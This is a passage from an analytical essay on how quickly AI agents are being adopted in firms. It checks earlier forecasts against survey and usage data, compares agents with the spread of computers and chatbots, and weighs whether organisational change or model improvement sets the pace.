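Altman wrote that these things "may" happen, a qualifier that people who quote him often omit. Firms in 26 fields were using or testing agents during 2025, so agents had arguably joined the workforce. Their effect on output is much harder to find. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI of any kind had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, so agents can't have made much difference at those firms either. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the real shift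 to using agents at work to the start of 2026, so Altman was about a year early on use, and his forecast for output may still be premature.

*AI 2027* was accurate about consumer agents. It described people asking an agent to order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, with the agent checking before it bought anything, and predicted that few people would use one regularly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and soon lost most of its users. This was one of the easier predictions, since OpenAI's Operator had already been on sale for over two months when the scenario was published. The forecast of a cheaper model was harder to make. GPT-6.1 Terra costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra and matched it on one test of professional tasks, although the scenario's cheap model was a different kind of release from a fictional company.

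The job forecast is hard to judge because the best official figures are old. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their workforce and 2.3% said it had increased it. In every sector except information, which includes software publishers, at least 92% of firms reported no change. These figures count firms rather than jobs, don't separate junior programmers from other staff, and predate most of the growth in Codex.

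The milestones for 2027 are far more demanding, and the scenario's early successes are weak evidence for them. Anyone who expected agents to improve steadily could have got 2025 and 2026 about right without believing that AI would soon surpass the best programmers.

Gartner's forecast of cancellations will be hard to check even after its deadline, because nobody has a full list of agent projects. Firms could also cancel 40% of their projects and still use agents far more than before. A firm that starts ten projects and drops four still has six new agents. Gartner evidently saw no contradiction, since it published the cancellation forecast together with a prediction that agents would make 15% of daily work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024.

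Firms have become good at predicting their own short-term use of AI. TechInformed describes *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compares firms' plans with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Their more recent predictions have been too low. In spring 2026, their answers implied that about 22% would be using AI by the autumn, 2.6 percentage points below the rate the Census Bureau then found.

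The executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. If they are right, agents will have spread by early 2029 without transforming most firms.

### Computers, the internet and chatbots

About 8% of American households had a computer in 1984, and the share didn't pass half until 2000. Home internet access rose from 18% in 1997 to half in 2001, helped by the computers people had already bought. Chatbots spread faster. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that 39% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. They put internet use at about 20% after two years.

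These comparisons treat different levels of use as equivalent. A household that bought a computer in 1984 spent a large sum and probably meant to use it, while trying a chatbot costs nothing.

So far, agents have spread more slowly than chatbots did. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after its launch. Codex and ChatGPT Work had 35 million about 16 months after Codex came out, even though OpenAI could offer them to an enormous existing audience. But growth accelerated sharply, with most of those users arriving in the last ten weeks of that period.

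The history of computers at work is a better guide to economic effects. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and nearly half did by 1993, but national productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. One common explanation is that firms first used computers to do their old paperwork faster and took years to reorganise around them.

### What sets the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Before a firm can hand its invoices to an AI agent, for example, someone has to write down the exceptions that only one clerk knows, decide who answers for a mistake, and find new work for the people who used to do the job. A better model does little to speed up these steps.

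OpenAI's data support this view. Each month, it compares the tenth of its large customers that produce the most tokens per user with customers in the middle of the range. The gap grew from 2.6-fold in January 2026 to 8.3-fold in June, although both groups had access to the same models. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found a positive link between AI use and labour productivity, but this link could also arise because productive firms are quicker to adopt AI. In the paper's foreword, the president of Eurochambres, which represents Europe's chambers of commerce, stresses that firms also need skills, data, investment and organisational change.

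Others expect agents to spread much faster than computers did. Agents need no new machines, and a seller can improve every customer's agent overnight. Agents can also partly install themselves by reading a program's manual, writing the code that connects it to another program, or using the same screens as the staff. In autumn 2026, for example, shopping agents' orders through shops' ordinary web pages grew far faster than their orders through connections that shops had to set up.

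The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He agreed that fitting early AI systems into a firm takes a lot of tedious work, but he expected that a later agent could join a company much as a remote employee does, with an account, a computer and a manager, which would make most of that work unnecessary. Firms that had barely used the earlier systems might then adopt the new one very quickly, so slow adoption until then would be poor evidence of the later pace.

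The European user counts support the view that use will spread faster. A better product is a more plausible cause of the growth than reorganisation, because ChatGPT Work launched during those five months, and small businesses in 27 countries with different laws, languages and industries are unlikely to have all reorganised at the same time. Among large customers, growth is also fastest outside engineering. Between February and June, weekly Codex users increased 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering, though the legal and sales figures started very low.

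Much of this evidence fits both views because it concerns different levels of use. A new product can raise weekly use within months, since one employee can start using it without changing anyone else's job. Raising the share of tasks that agents do usually requires the firm to change. It may also require more attention than people have. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several agents at once.

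The main disagreement is therefore about how much of the organisational work agents can take over. If a firm needs 24 months to make full use of an agent, with six spent connecting software and 18 spent on approvals, training and new procedures, then agents that cut the software work by 90% reduce the total only to 18.6 months. If the software work takes 18 months and the organisational work six, the same cut reduces the total to 7.8 months.

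The proportions surely vary between firms. The owner of a small shop can decide in an afternoon to let an agent answer suppliers' emails. A hospital that wants an agent to schedule operations has to consult its surgeons, lawyers, insurers and unions, and a better model won't speed up those consultations.
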